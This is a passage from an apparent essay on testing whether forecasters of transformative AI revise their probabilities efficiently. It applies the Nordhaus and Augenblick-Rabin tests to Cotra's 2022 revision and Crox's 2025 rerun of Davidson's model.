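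Hiding the direction of a revision is harder, because anyone who understands the model knows that a higher compute requirement means a later date. Dividing the work would help. Someone who studies chip prices can estimate them without knowing the other inputs or the date they produce, and another person can judge whether a proposed correction is right from a description that omits its effect on the date. This takes more effort than having one person do everything in a spreadsheet, but a few outside judges might be enough for the most important inputs.

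### Are successive revisions predictable?

If a forecaster uses all the evidence she has, her past revisions shouldn't help predict the next one. The economist William Nordhaus turned this into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) by checking whether successive revisions to forecasts of the same event tended to go in the same direction. They often did in the published forecasts he examined, which suggests that forecasters absorb news too slowly.

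Revising too little, which Cotra worries about, would produce this pattern of predictable revisions. Suppose the evidence justifies a move from 15% to 35%, but the forecaster closes only half the remaining gap each year to avoid looking unreliable. Her probability rises to 25%, then to 30%, then to 32.5%. An observer who saw the first two revisions could predict the third without knowing anything about AI.

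The test has to use the probability of one fixed event rather than a median date, because a median can move later without any error. For example, if the chance of transformative AI arriving is the same every year, the median moves back a year for each year it doesn't arrive. The test also has to count the size of each revision as well as its direction, because an honest forecaster can make many small revisions in one direction and a rare large one in the other.

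Few forecasters have published enough numbers for such a test. Karnofsky gave at least 10% for TAI by 2036 in both 2016 and 2021. By late 2025, according to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he was above 50% for the same year. If he meant exactly 10% both times, he had already moved slightly towards earlier dates by 2021, because five of the twenty years had passed without TAI. At a constant yearly chance, 10% would have fallen to 7.6%, so staying at 10% multiplied the odds by about 1.35. But "at least 10%" would also fit a move from 12% to 30%. Two revisions stated this loosely are not enough to tell whether he was slow to react.

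### Do beliefs move more than uncertainty falls?

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a more general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). It compares how far a forecaster's probability moves with how much more certain she becomes. For a probability that goes from p₀ to p₁,

movement = (p₁ − p₀)²

reduction in uncertainty = p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)

Uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the forecaster updates correctly, the movement, (p₁ − p₀)², equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. This is because the zero-expectation rule makes the average of p₁ equal to p₀, so both averages equal the average of p₁², minus p₀². With several revisions, the comparison is between total movement and the overall reduction in uncertainty. Beliefs that repeatedly swing up and down without getting closer to an answer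 show too much movement, while beliefs that react too slowly tend to show too little.

Cotra's probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%:

- The movement is 0.20², or 0.04.
- Her uncertainty went from 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 to 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, so the reduction is −0.10.
- The movement exceeds the reduction by 0.14.

A forecaster who makes no mistakes can easily move a long way and become less certain, as she did, so those changes alone don't show that she overreacted. In the earlier example, the forecaster waiting for a test result started at 15% and moved to either 34.6% or 8.1%.

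| Test result | Probability of this result | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 26% | 0.038 | −0.099 | 0.137 |
| Not strong | 74% | 0.005 | 0.053 | −0.048 |
| Average | – | 0.0135 | 0.0135 | 0 |

Her updating is perfect by construction, yet about a quarter of the time she ends up with almost the same excess as Cotra.

For a single revision, the excess simplifies to

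(p₁ − p₀) × (1 − 2p₀)

Anyone who starts below 50% therefore shows excess movement if they revise up and too little if they revise down. With only one revision, the test measures the direction and size of that revision, not whether it was justified.

The test becomes useful with many independent questions, because honest surprises then cancel out. In the example, the excess varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If a forecaster's beliefs moved 0.02 too much on average, it would take around 66 such questions for the average excess to be two standard errors above zero. Forecasters of TAI have one main question, and collecting many forecasters doesn't solve this because they all watch the same AI systems. If progress surprised everyone after 2020, honest forecasters would all have moved up together.

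A better approach would be to ask each forecaster for probabilities on many smaller events over the next year or two, such as changes in chip prices, training costs and benchmark scores. If she revises these too much or too little, readers have some reason to expect her to do the same with her forecast of transformative AI. This would be weak evidence, since she may not have a preferred answer about chip prices, as she might about transformative AI.

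### Two revisions put to the tests

Judged by its reasons, Cotra's 2022 revision looks fairly well warranted. She accepted several reasons for later dates, including the Chinchilla result, which others argued should have made the date earlier. Her main reason, that automating AI research is easier than automating science in general, was also testable. If it is right, AI should speed up the work of AI developers while it still does little for most other scientists. Later evidence of faster progress at Anthropic fits this, although other people expected it too. But one of her reasons for later dates, the shortage of useful products, looked much weaker once ChatGPT came out.

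The size of the revision is harder to defend. She chose the new probability first and then calculated the factor of 3.05 from the old and new probabilities, so it doesn't measure how strong her reasons were. Five weak reasons, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, would produce that factor if they were independent. But hers weren't, because the shorter training horizon and the greater weight on language models both relied partly on the lower bar. If she had given each reason a ratio first and then multiplied the ratios, readers could have checked the size of the revision as well as its direction.

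Her search for reasons was one-sided by her own account, and she couldn't hide the result from herself. So there is a good case for moving the date earlier, but only a weak one for moving it by ten years. The tests don't show that social pressure caused the revision, but they can't rule out that it affected how far the date moved.

Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's model is easier to assess because he published each step separately. Replacing the old growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. This step passes the reversal test about as well as any revision could. Crox set out to replace old assumptions with measured values, so slower growth would have moved the date later by the same procedure. Researchers can also check the step's predictions every year by measuring how fast compute and algorithms are growing.

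His assumption that AI could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which brought the date forward to late 2028, has much weaker support. A forecaster who preferred a later date could have assumed zero with about as much justification. To test the 2.5% figure, researchers would have to list the tasks, decide what counts as automating one, and measure the share again as AI improves.

Crox's scenarios for slower growth then brought the mean date back to 2030, which Astral Codex Ten describes as matching the current mood. Nothing suggests that Crox stopped there for that reason, but his analysis also produced 2034 and 2028, and a modeller who wanted to agree with current opinion would have known to choose 2030. The match is therefore not independent evidence for 2030. Because Crox published his steps, a reader who doubts the 2.5% can leave it out and start from 2034.
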